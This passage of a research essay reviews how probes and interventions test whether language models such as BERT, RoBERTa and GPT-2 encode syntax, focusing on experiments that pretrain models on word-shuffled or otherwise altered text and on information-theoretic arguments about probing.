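*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* tests Llama-2 7B, Mistral 7B and BERT-large. It measures each word's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it) and checks whether the structural probe finds fewer links between words with high surprisal. On the English Web Treebank, surprisal made little or no difference to how many links the probe found. Diego-Simón and colleagues take this as a sign that probes should handle nonsensical sentences better than long-distance links. The evidence is indirect, because a surprising word in a meaningful sentence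 is still a familiar word.

Distance between words mattered much more. In simple sentences such as *The cat quickly and silently walks*, putting three words between the subject and verb lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The keys to the cabinet are big*, the probe tends to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*. So these probes are sensitive to word order, but often only in that they favour links between nearby words.

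In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) also study swapped nouns, starting from 94 sentences such as *The lawyer saved the author*. For each sentence, they wrote a passive version with the same meaning (*The author was saved by the lawyer*), a version with the nouns swapped (*The author saved the lawyer*), and control versions with near-synonyms. They then measured how similar each version's vector was to the original's in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, an eight-billion-parameter model.

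The similarity of the vectors depended much more on the form of the sentences than on whether the lawyer did the saving or was saved, although the lawyer's role did affect how similar people judged the sentences to be. Denning and colleagues found little evidence that any subset of the hidden units encoded who did what to whom, but some attention heads captured it reliably.

This result seems to conflict with that of Papadimitriou and colleagues because the two studies measure different things. One is about whether a noun is the grammatical subject, and the other is about who acted. In the passive sentence, *author* is the subject although the lawyer did the saving. A trained probe can also detect a weak signal that has almost no influence on the overall similarity of two vectors. The two results suggest that a model can clearly mark a noun as the subject without making the event a prominent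 part of its representation.

Some studies measure how language models behave on nonsense words instead of training a probe. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compares sentences that follow the hierarchical rules of human languages with sentences that follow artificial rules based on linear order. Language models do better on the hierarchical sentences. This advantage is significantly smaller with made-up words than with English words, but it remains in every model tested.

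*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) uses structural priming, the tendency to expect a construction again after seeing it once. The first sentence in each pair was grammatical but nonsensical, such as *the iron threw the hero to the chocolate*. The models' behavior varied by construction, and the author concludes that their encoding of structure depends partly on plausibility. Graichen and colleagues note that models often do worse on agreement when words are rare or invented, so they consider it an open question when models fall back on surface statistics.

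### Swapped sentences for shuffled models

Sinha and colleagues averaged attachment scores over ordinary sentences, where word order is usually redundant. The 7.6-point gap between the natural-order and word-shuffled models on the Penn Treebank may therefore understate how differently the two represent word order. Averages can hide such differences. With the subject probe, early and late layers of BERT score similarly on average, but only the late layers get the unusual sentences right.

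The later layers of normal BERT distinguish *The onion chopped the chef* from *The chef chopped the onion*, which co-occurrence alone can't explain. A high parsing score for a shuffled model is therefore no evidence that normal BERT lacks syntax.

The obvious next step is to run the subject probe on the models that Sinha and colleagues released, since Papadimitriou and colleagues tested only models pretrained on ordinary text. If the word-shuffled model got only one sentence of each swapped pair right at every layer, while the natural-order model got both right, the difference would have to come from word order in pretraining. If the shuffled model also got both right, position embeddings and the probe's own training would be enough to pass the test, and passing it would be only weak evidence of what the model had learned.

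## Shuffled training of models that predict the next word

Sinha and colleagues shuffled the training text of RoBERTa, which predicts missing words from the words on both sides. Current large language models read from left to right and predict the next token. Research on syntax has mostly studied the older type. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results, and only 13% of the studies compare the two types. The RoBERTa results may not carry over to next-word models, because those models use word order differently.

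### Order and position in left-to-right models

A masked language model can often fill a gap without knowing the order of the other words, but a next-word model predicts every token from the ones before it, so order matters at each step. A verb is likely after *The old dog*, but if a shuffled sentence begins *dog a cat The*, any of the remaining words could come next.

Next-word models can also get position information without position embeddings, because their attention is causal, so each token takes in information only from itself and earlier tokens. The vector for *dog* draws on two other words in *The old dog chased a small cat* but on six in *A small cat chased the old dog*. The two vectors therefore differ even without position embeddings, which they would not in BERT.

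Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained next-word models with 1.3 billion parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. Perplexity was 13.10 without position embeddings and 13.05 with learned ones. The best method they tried for supplying positions reached 12.51, so explicit positions still help a little. A masked language model had a perplexity of 4.06 with position embeddings but failed without them, at 147.18.

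Haviv and colleagues trained a small classifier on each layer to predict a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. In the first layer of the model without position embeddings, the classifier did no better than chance. By the middle layers, it did about as well as on the model with learned position embeddings. They suspect that causal attention lets the model estimate how many tokens come before each one. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes the effect to the similarity of nearby embeddings.

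The model also uses this information. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens that came before a randomly chosen token, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. If the unit is bits, which fits the model's perplexity, the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 2,000. Some of the rise in loss may come from the unfamiliar input.

A no-position control, which removes a model's position embeddings, takes away nearly all of RoBERTa's information about word order but leaves a next-word model working almost normally. To remove order information from a next-word model, researchers therefore have to alter the training text.

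### Training GPT-2 on altered English

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, did this to test a claim by Noam Chomsky and others that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on altered versions of BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words that approximates what an English-speaking child hears and reads. For each language, they trained five models from different random seeds, each for 3,000 steps, or about 11 passes through the text.

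The table shows how the main alterations could change two sentences if each word is one token. In the reversed languages, MARK stands for a special token the researchers inserted at a random position.

| Alteration | *The old dog chased a small cat* | *A tall girl bought the red hat* |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh random shuffle | *dog a cat The small chased old* | *red A bought hat tall the girl* |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | *dog a cat The small chased old* | *girl the hat A red bought tall* |
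| Local shuffle in windows of three | *dog The old small chased a cat* | *girl A tall red bought the hat* |
| Every other token first | *The dog a cat old chased small* | *A girl the hat tall bought red* |
| Partial reversal | *The old dog* MARK *cat small a chased* | *A* MARK *hat red the bought girl tall* |
| Full reversal | *cat small a chased* MARK *dog old The* | *hat red the bought girl tall* MARK *A* |

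Kallini and colleagues shuffled tokens instead of whole words, so the pieces of a word did not stay together. This removes the first of the leaks that Abdou and colleagues found in the RoBERTa text.

### Fixed shuffles as a reversible code

A fixed shuffle is reversible, so the shuffled text contains the same information as the original, but a fresh random shuffle follows no rule that could be recovered and loses the original order.

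The difference matters for perplexity, which for a sentence of N tokens is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

Suppose a reader knows in advance which seven words a sentence contains. If the words are in a fresh random order, the reader has a one-in-seven chance of guessing the first word, a one-in-six chance of guessing the next, and so on. Each order therefore has a probability of 1 in 5,040, and the perplexity is 5,040^(1/7), or 3.4. In normal English, the seven example words form about a dozen ordinary sentences. If these were equally likely, the perplexity would be 12^(1/7), or 1.4. No model, however large, can close this gap. With a fixed shuffle, a perfect learner would do exactly as well as on English, so any gap in performance reflects how hard the shuffle is to learn.

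The permutation is harder to learn for a model that reads left to right. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anything Goes?* that it depends on the sentence's length, which a next-word model cannot observe directly. After three tokens, the sentence could still have seven tokens or eight, and the two lengths have different permutations. A masked language model has the whole sentence as input, so it could probably identify the permutation more easily.

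In the RoBERTa study, sentences of the same length may have shared a permutation. If so, the word-shuffled model trained on something close to a fixed shuffle. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 small can learn fixed shuffles to some extent. Each model trained on a fixed shuffle predicted text in its own permutations better than text in the other models' permutations or in random order. They suggest that fixed shuffles may also be easier to predict because certain sentence lengths are so common. This limits the variety of permutations, so words with similar functions may often end up in the same positions.

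### How well GPT-2 learned each language

The perplexities separated clearly after about 500 training steps. They were highest for the fresh random shuffle, followed by the three fixed shuffles, which used different seeds. Local shuffles came next, with lower perplexity for smaller windows. Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity throughout. The ranking was similar in models without position embeddings, as one would expect if causal attention already provides position information.

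Kallini and colleagues plot these results without listing the values. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the same alterations to a ten-million-word version of BabyLM. GPT-2's perplexity was 23.2 on English, 30.3 with every other token first, 36.8 for a fixed shuffle and 42.7 for the fresh random shuffle. The fixed shuffle therefore raised perplexity by about a third less than the random one.

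Reversal raised perplexity much less than shuffling did. In the figures from Jia and colleagues, full reversal raised it by 1% and partial reversal by 10%, compared with English that contained the same marker. Reversed text keeps neighbouring words together. Kallini and colleagues think that GPT-2 prefers English because of information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. That would explain why reversed text was easy to learn and why difficulty rose steadily with the size of the shuffling window. It also fits the RoBERTa result that keeping runs of two to four words together preserved most of the parsing score.

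### How the models handle agreement

Kallini and colleagues also looked inside some models, but only those trained on a milder alteration, which replaced present-tense verb endings with a singular or plural marker. The marker directly follows the verb in the control language and comes four tokens or four words later in the other two. In the four-word version, *The dog chases a small cat around the garden* becomes *The dog chase a small cat around* + singular marker + *the garden*.

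To find where a model keeps track of number, they ran an intervention:

1. Give the model the text up to the marker, *The dog chase a small cat around*.
2. Give it the same text with a plural subject, *The dogs chase a small cat around*.
3. Copy the vector at one layer and one position from the plural run into the singular run.
4. Check whether the model now gives the plural marker a higher probability than the singular one.

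If the prediction switches, the copied vector carried the information about number. Unlike a probe, this test shows that the model uses the information.

In all three languages, copying the subject's vector caused the switch in the layers up to about the third, and copying the vector of the last token before the marker caused it in later layers. The models had moved the subject's number to that last token, where they predict the marker. The control model reached nearly 100% after about 1,500 steps, earlier than the other two.

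The three models learned the same mechanism at different speeds, but this doesn't show that they prefer grammatical rules to counting. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that the control marker is next to the verb while the other markers are four words away, so the comparison can't separate the effect of counting from that of distance. He proposes a control in which the marker is also away from the verb but is placed according to phrases, for example after the object. In *He clean the bookshelf with glee*, the marker would then follow *bookshelf*, whereas the counting rule puts it after *glee*.

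### Other languages

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 12 languages from four families. They used a million sentences translated into every language, so that differences in content could not affect the comparison, and included only shuffles that follow a fixed rule. At every point in training, the natural language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions, except in Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly but not significantly lower perplexity. Some of the gaps faded late in training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

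The separation was weaker across languages. Natural Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three. A classifier that used only perplexity to separate natural from altered languages reached an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

Yang and colleagues also reordered only the words inside noun phrases. When every phrase followed the same order, perplexity was lower than for the natural language, even with orders that no known language uses, although some of the differences were not significant. They suggest that strict rules make text more predictable than real English, which allows exceptions such as *a beautiful five days*. Perplexity partly measures regularity, so a low value doesn't show that a language is natural.

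Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, came to the opposite conclusion from Kallini and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The natural language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce (p = 0.892). Swapping neighbouring tokens made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal and swapping only the first and third tokens each did so in only two.

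This result is weaker evidence about shuffling than the total suggests. The total counts only the direction of each difference, so a tiny difference has the same weight as a large one, and swapping two tokens per sentence changes very little. The experiment also did not include a fresh random shuffle. Ziv and colleagues used whole words as tokens, whereas Kallini and colleagues also scrambled the pieces of words, which may have made their shuffles harder to learn. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that such choices could change the results, but argue that a sound measure of learnability shouldn't be so sensitive to them.

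### Larger models

Jia and colleagues tested whether larger models overcome the difficulty. The table gives perplexity on English and the percentage increase for three alterations.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.24 | 4.58 | 4.40 | 2.71 | 2.49 | 2.47 |
| Every other token first | +30% | +17% | +15% | +13% | +12% | +10% |
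| Fixed shuffle | +58% | +39% | +37% | +22% | +23% | +17% |
| Fresh random shuffle | +84% | +88% | +92% | +34% | +39% | +39% |

Within each family, the gap for fixed shuffles tends to shrink in the largest model, while the gap for random shuffles grows. One would expect this, because a fixed shuffle can be reversed but a random one permanently removes information about word order. A better model learns to undo more of the fixed shuffle, but it also predicts ordinary word order better, so random order worsens its predictions more.

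Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar and can therefore master altered languages. However, their larger models had already learned ordinary English before training on altered text, as BERT had in Gauthier and Levy's experiment. The experiments show that a model can adapt its knowledge of English to a code, which is easier than learning a language from coded text alone.

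The absolute perplexities also look too low. Qwen2.5 14B reportedly reached 3.44, but even a reader who knew the tokens in advance would have a perplexity of at least 4.5 on ten different tokens in a fresh random order, and BabyLM sentences average about ten words. The average may include easily predicted tokens such as padding, so the trends within a model family are more reliable than the absolute values.

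### The dispute over human-like preferences

Critics and defenders agree on most of the measurements but disagree about what they show. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that a random shuffle is hard to learn because it has no structure. They add that a fixed shuffle creates a different random language for each sentence length, and that many languages are harder to learn than one. They give more weight to altered languages that models learn almost as easily as English, such as reversed text. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ranking of languages arbitrary because there is no linguistic measure of how much more impossible one language is than another.

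*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports a new experiment in which models again learned natural and impossible languages differently. In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that models often learned word orders that are merely unusual across languages more slowly than common ones, but ended up equally good at both on some measures. In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) now treat agreement and disagreement with human learning as equally useful evidence. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by coauthors of the original experiment, likewise examines which learning biases explain the pattern of successes and failures.

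Bowers and Mitchell are right that a model's difficulty with random text is not evidence of a human-like bias. The difficulty is still useful for testing probes, because it shows that shuffling removes something a next-word model would otherwise learn.

### Supervised probes on shuffled next-word models

No published study seems to have trained a dependency probe on next-word models pretrained on shuffled text. Kallini and colleagues came closest with a phrase-labelling probe in their appendix, but they applied it only to models trained on the reversed and marker languages. They left out the models trained on shuffled languages because shuffling scatters the words of a phrase.

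The probe used the average vector of a phrase, such as *strawberry ice cream*, to classify it as one of five equally common kinds, so chance accuracy was 20%. Accuracy hardly differed between models, with one exception. When the models had no position embeddings, the one trained on partial reversal did clearly worse, but it caught up after about 2,000 steps.

These small differences are little evidence about syntax. The researchers gave the probe the start and end of each phrase, and one can often identify a phrase's type from its words alone. For example, a phrase that contains *into* is probably prepositional. Comparisons with an untrained model and a model trained on random words would show how much of the accuracy comes from word identity, but the appendix includes neither.

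Repeating the RoBERTa study on GPT-2 small would need these training texts:

| Training text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Natural order, with and without position embeddings | How much explicit positions add to the probe score |
| Fresh random shuffle of tokens | Co-occurrence alone, without the leak from intact words |
| Fresh random shuffle of words before splitting | How much that leak adds |
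| Fixed shuffle for each length | Whether a model that can learn the code also learns syntax |
| 2-gram and 4-gram shuffles | How far local order is enough |
| Words drawn at random by frequency | The lower bound without co-occurrence |

Training these eight versions with five seeds each would take about 960 hours on one graphics processor, at the 24 hours per model that Kallini and colleagues report. Their whole study took about 1,800 hours. An untrained GPT-2 would add no training time and would supply the baseline missing from the probe tables of Sinha and colleagues.

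The probe could be the bilinear one that Abdou and colleagues used, trained at every layer on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank. Each word's vector should come from its last subword, because the vectors for earlier subwords contain no information about the word's ending. Links should also be scored separately by direction, because a link may be harder to find when the head comes later. In *The old dog*, the vector for *dog* can contain information about *The*, but the vector for *The* contains nothing about *dog*. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* also examines how deep a link lies in the tree, which would help to distinguish structure from distance.

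For the model trained on a fixed shuffle, researchers should probe both ordinary sentences and sentences shuffled the same way, using the original sentence's tree for both. A high score only on the shuffled sentences would suggest that the model had learned to represent relations between words despite the shuffle. If it scored no higher on either kind of sentence than the model trained on random words, that would suggest it hadn't learned the shuffle well enough to improve the probe's score.

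## Whether guessing a tree from co-occurring words counts as syntax

If a probe recovers much of a sentence's tree from a model trained on text with shuffled words, one can blame the probe, doubt that the shuffling really removed word order, or argue that words occurring together are legitimate evidence of grammar. The choice depends partly on how much of a tree the words reveal by themselves and how much their order adds.

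### Words and order as separate sources of information

Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. One bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A sentence is its words plus their order, so the chain rule of information theory gives

I(tree; sentence) = I(tree; words) + I(tree; order | words).

"Words" means the unordered collection, and the bar means "when one already knows". If H stands for uncertainty, the two parts on the right are

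I(tree; words) = H(tree) − H(tree | words),

I(tree; order | words) = H(tree | words) − H(tree | words, order).

Adding them cancels H(tree | words) and leaves the information in the whole sentence.

*Dog chased cat* and *cat chased dog* contain the same words. A reader who gets them in no particular order can still work out that *chased* is the root and that both nouns depend on it. This belongs to the word term, I(tree; words). The reader can't tell which noun is the subject, and the order term supplies that. If the two sentences are equally common, the order term is worth one bit here. If dogs do the chasing in 90% of such sentences, it is worth only

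−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits,

because a reader who always guesses *dog* will usually be right.

For this pair, order matters only if the tree has relation labels such as "subject". In longer sentences, word order also affects which words are linked, since it shows which noun an article or adjective belongs to.

Full word shuffling removes the order term from the training text, apart from the leaks, but leaves the word term, so what the model learns about English can help a probe only with the word term. But researchers usually probe the model with ordinary sentences, and the probe can still use the order term because the vectors encode word positions. The probe is restricted to the word term only when its input is also scrambled, in both training and testing.

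### The likeliest order and the actual one

Sinha and colleagues argue that co-occurrence, which they call distributional information, explains most of the success of masked language models. They take the scores of their shuffled models as a sign that the probes may be deficient.

They also consider whether a model could learn the normal order from unordered text and so acquire syntax. They point to the poor agreement scores and object that such a model would learn only the most likely order, whereas syntax "is about the actual order". If it received *dog*, *chased* and *cat*, and dogs did the chasing 90% of the time, it would put *dog* first every time. It would get the subject right in 90% of the sentences and wrong whenever a cat chased a dog. This accuracy would look like knowledge of grammar, although the model had only guessed what usually happens.

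This is a good reason to distrust averages, but it applies less directly to the probed models, which received ordinary sentences with positions and did not need to guess the order. The claim about co-occurrence also fits the fine-tuning results better than the parsing scores, where the word-shuffled model did no better than the one trained on random words. The probes may well be deficient, but co-occurrence is not the main reason.

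Sinha and colleagues leave open whether researchers need harder tests or have overestimated how much people themselves depend on word order. People might infer much of a sentence's meaning from what they know about the world.

### Order that shuffling leaves behind

Abdou and colleagues question whether the shuffled models had no access to word order. They conclude that these models retain some information about it, "largely at the local level", and therefore urge caution about earlier results. A score from a model that had access to some word order can't show how well a model performs without any.

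Abdou and colleagues' argument is strongest for the n-gram-shuffled models, which kept most of the natural-order model's lead in parsing. They support it with a 2020 brain-imaging study by Mollica and colleagues, in which the brain's language network responded about as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones if related words stayed close together. When scrambling moved related words far apart, the response fell to the level for lists of unconnected words. Abdou and colleagues compare the milder scrambling to 4-gram shuffling and the stronger to word shuffling. If local order is enough for people to combine words into phrases, a probe that succeeds on the 4-gram-shuffled model still relies on syntax.

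The leaks explain less when words are fully shuffled. Text made of randomly drawn words also keeps the pieces of each word together. That leak may help explain why both models score well, but it gives the word-shuffled model no advantage over the one trained on randomly drawn words.

### Distribution as evidence for grammar

The "distributional hypothesis" in the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), he argued that linguists can describe a language completely by where its parts occur relative to one another, "without intrusion of other features such as history or meaning". They group elements that occur in the same places into classes, then describe how the classes combine. For example, *dog* and *cat* both follow *the* and precede *chased*, so they go into one class. According to Lenci and Sahlgren in *Distributional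 Semantics*, the principle is that two elements with identical distributions are functionally equivalent.

This suggests a different response to the shuffling results. If linguists discover grammatical classes by checking which words occur where, then a model that recovers a tree from the same kind of evidence would also be finding syntax, and it would be misleading to contrast syntax with "mere" statistics.

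Human readers also use evidence about which words go together. Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, point out that in *the dog chased the cat from the room*, the phrase *from the room* could describe either the chase or the cat. The words and their order allow both trees. Readers choose the more plausible one, and this choice still counts as parsing.

However, calling unordered co-occurrence "distributional" leaves out order, an essential part of Harris's definition. He defines the environment of an element as the other elements it occurs with, "each in a particular position". Word shuffling preserves which words occur together but destroys their positions, so text in which *old* comes before *dog* looks the same as text in which it comes after. Harris's argument is therefore a much better defense of the n-gram-shuffled models, whose text preserves many of these positions,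 than of the word-shuffled one. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, observe that language-processing papers often cite Harris without engaging closely with his ideas.

Harris also says that linguists can state exactly how word classes combine, for example that an article comes before its noun, but can give only probabilities for how individual words such as *old* and *dog* combine. Probes do only slightly worse on nonsense sentences made of real words, which suggests that, on normally trained models, they rely mostly on word classes.

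Harris also distinguishes whether a structure exists in a language from whether it exists in its speakers. Analysing utterances answers only the first question. For the second, he wants outside evidence, such as association tests or new words that speakers form on the same pattern, like *analyticity* from *analytic*. Similarly, a treebank describes English, and a probe that maps a model's vectors to the treebank's trees doesn't establish that the model follows the same patterns when it predicts words. Behavioural tests are closer to the evidence Harris asked for.

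### Word order as one way to mark structure

Kulmizev and Nivre object to treating word order as syntax. They distinguish syntactic structure, an abstract hierarchy of relations, from coding properties, the devices a language uses to mark that structure. Coding properties include word order, function words, case endings and agreement.

Their example is the Finnish sentence *koira jahtasi kissan huoneesta*, "the dog chased the cat from the room". The form of *koira* marks the dog as the subject, *kissan* is in the case used for the object, and the ending of *huoneesta* means "from". In principle, a speaker can put the four words in any order without changing who chased whom, although some orders are less natural or shift the emphasis.

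Finnish and English thus have roughly the same tree here, but Finnish marks the subject and object in the word term, while English marks them in the order term. A probe that found the subject in a shuffled Finnish sentence could have read it from the case endings. Case endings are part of grammar, so information that remains after shuffling can still be syntactic.

Some syntactic information survives shuffling in English too. In *chases the cats the dog*, the verb is singular, so *the dog* must be the subject. The clue disappears in *chased the cats the dog*, because English marks agreement on few verb forms. Kulmizev and Nivre conclude that a model can be insensitive to word order and still have learned syntax.

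English may therefore exaggerate the issue. It marks so much of its grammar through word order that shuffling removes an unusually large part of that grammar, and the rest is easily mistaken for guesswork. Shuffling Finnish would remove less, so a high probe score on a shuffled Finnish model would be weaker evidence against the probe. Sinha and colleagues leave open whether other languages would show the same effect. This is hard to judge because research concentrates on English, which is the only language covered in 69% of the articles that Graichen and colleagues reviewed. A language's endings also help only if the model uses them, and the multilingual models that Feldman, Barak and Peng tested rarely filled gaps correctly in scrambled Russian despite its case endings.

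The tree is partly a matter of convention. Some annotation schemes treat *room* as the head of *from the room*, and others treat *from* as the head. Kulmizev and Nivre therefore ask whether a high attachment score means that the model encodes the particular trees used for scoring, or whether a probe could recover a different plausible analysis equally well. An earlier study by Kulmizev and other colleagues found little difference between two such schemes on some treebanks and clear preferences on others.

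### What a language model can add to a sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, which defines probing as estimating the mutual information between a linguistic property and a model's vectors.

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, and processing data can't add information about something else. Therefore

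I(tree; BERT(sentence)) ≤ I(tree; sentence).

Pimentel and colleagues then assume that BERT never gives two words in different sentences or positions the same vector. That is reasonable in theory, because there are far more possible vectors than sentences. In principle, one could then recover the sentence from the vectors, so BERT loses no information either, and the two quantities are equal. Their proof concerns properties of individual words, such as parts of speech, but the same reasoning applies to trees.

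If the assumption holds, the natural-order model, the word-shuffled model and even an untrained network with position embeddings all contain the same information about the tree, so a perfect probe would score the same on each. The strong parser that Sinha and colleagues tried scored almost the same on all six models. The no-position model is an exception because its vectors don't reflect word order, so a probe that gets only those vectors, without their places in the sequence, can use only the word term.

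Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about the language rather than the model. They also reject the usual preference for simple probes. An imperfect probe can only underestimate the information,

I(tree; vectors) ≥ H(tree) − H_q(tree | vectors),

where H_q is the uncertainty that remains with the actual probe, so the best estimate comes from the best probe.

They trained such probes on multilingual BERT and on fastText's fixed word vectors in 11 languages. The table gives their English results in bits. For relation labels, the probe received the vectors of both linked words.

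| Task | Uncertainty at the start | Left with fastText | Left with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Relation label | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Fixed word vectors remove 89% of the uncertainty about parts of speech and 78% of the uncertainty about labels, while BERT removes 94% and 90%. Pimentel and colleagues interpret the gap, assuming perfect probes, as the information the sentence adds beyond the word's identity. The chain rule splits this information into two parts, which other words are present and what order they are in. These figures don't measure how much the words of a sentence reveal about its whole tree.

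In six of the 11 languages, fastText did slightly better than BERT on parts of speech, by up to 0.13 bits. In theory this can't happen, since each word can be identified from its BERT vector. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to limited data, which kept the probe from learning to extract all the information in BERT's vectors.

If the vectors always contain the tree, pretraining can only change how easily a limited probe, trained on a limited number of annotated sentences, can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues call this "ease of extraction". They knew of no accepted way to measure it, though they name a 2020 theory by Yilun Xu and colleagues, about the information a restricted predictor can use, as a possible exception. The shuffling experiments give a practical version of the question, which is how much more easily a particular probe with a particular training set can extract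 the tree after pretraining on ordered text than after pretraining on shuffled text.

### What follows from success and failure

Suppose that a probe does as well on a word-shuffled model as on the natural-order model. Its score on the natural-order model is then weak evidence of syntax, and some invented numbers show how weak. Say that, before probing, one thinks it equally likely that the natural-order model has learned syntax and that it hasn't. The probe succeeds 95% of the time if it has. If the shuffled control suggests that the probe also succeeds 90% of the time without learned syntax, a success raises the probability to only

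0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51%.

If the control suggests 10% instead, a success raises it to 90%.

The equal scores would not show that the natural-order model lacks syntax, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. They also would not show that the tree came from co-occurrence rather than word positions.

If the probe instead does much worse on the word-shuffled model, then pretraining on ordered text has made the tree easier to extract. The natural-order model could still have learned either a full hierarchy or only local patterns, such as an article coming shortly before its noun.

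A failure is also poor evidence about what models can learn, because another model may succeed. Kulmizev and Nivre distinguish what a model learns from what it can learn and what it needs to learn. Linzen and colleagues found in 2016 that an LSTM trained only on plain text mostly failed to learn agreement, while one trained on labelled examples succeeded. Two years later, Gulordava and colleagues got positive results from plain text, which showed that such learning is possible.

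Neither outcome shows whether the natural-order model uses syntax when it predicts words. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the model's activations, as Kallini and colleagues did when they copied vectors from one run of GPT-2 into another. In their review, Graichen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Ferrando and Costa-Jussà identified a mechanism for subject-verb agreement in the small model Gemma 2B. When they pushed the relevant activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones, the predicted verb switched between singular and plural. Only 19% of the studies in the review intervene in this way.

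Establishing whether a model needs syntax for a task is even harder. Glavaš and Vulić trained BERT and RoBERTa to parse before fine-tuning them on language tasks, and the extra training hardly helped. Kulmizev and Nivre say the models must have learned syntax, and it must have influenced their answers, before this result can be taken as a sign that the tasks don't need it. A clear improvement would have shown that syntax can help with the tasks, but not that they require it.

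Researchers could intervene on two models with similar probe scores, one pretrained on text in its natural order and the other on text with its words shuffled. In *The dogs near the cat ___ hungry*, they could alter the part of the vectors that a probe uses to link the verb to *dogs*, so that the probe links it to *cat* instead. If the natural-order model then switched from *are* to *is*, it would be using the information that the probe reads. If the same change had no effect on the shuffled model, the two scores would have different explanations.
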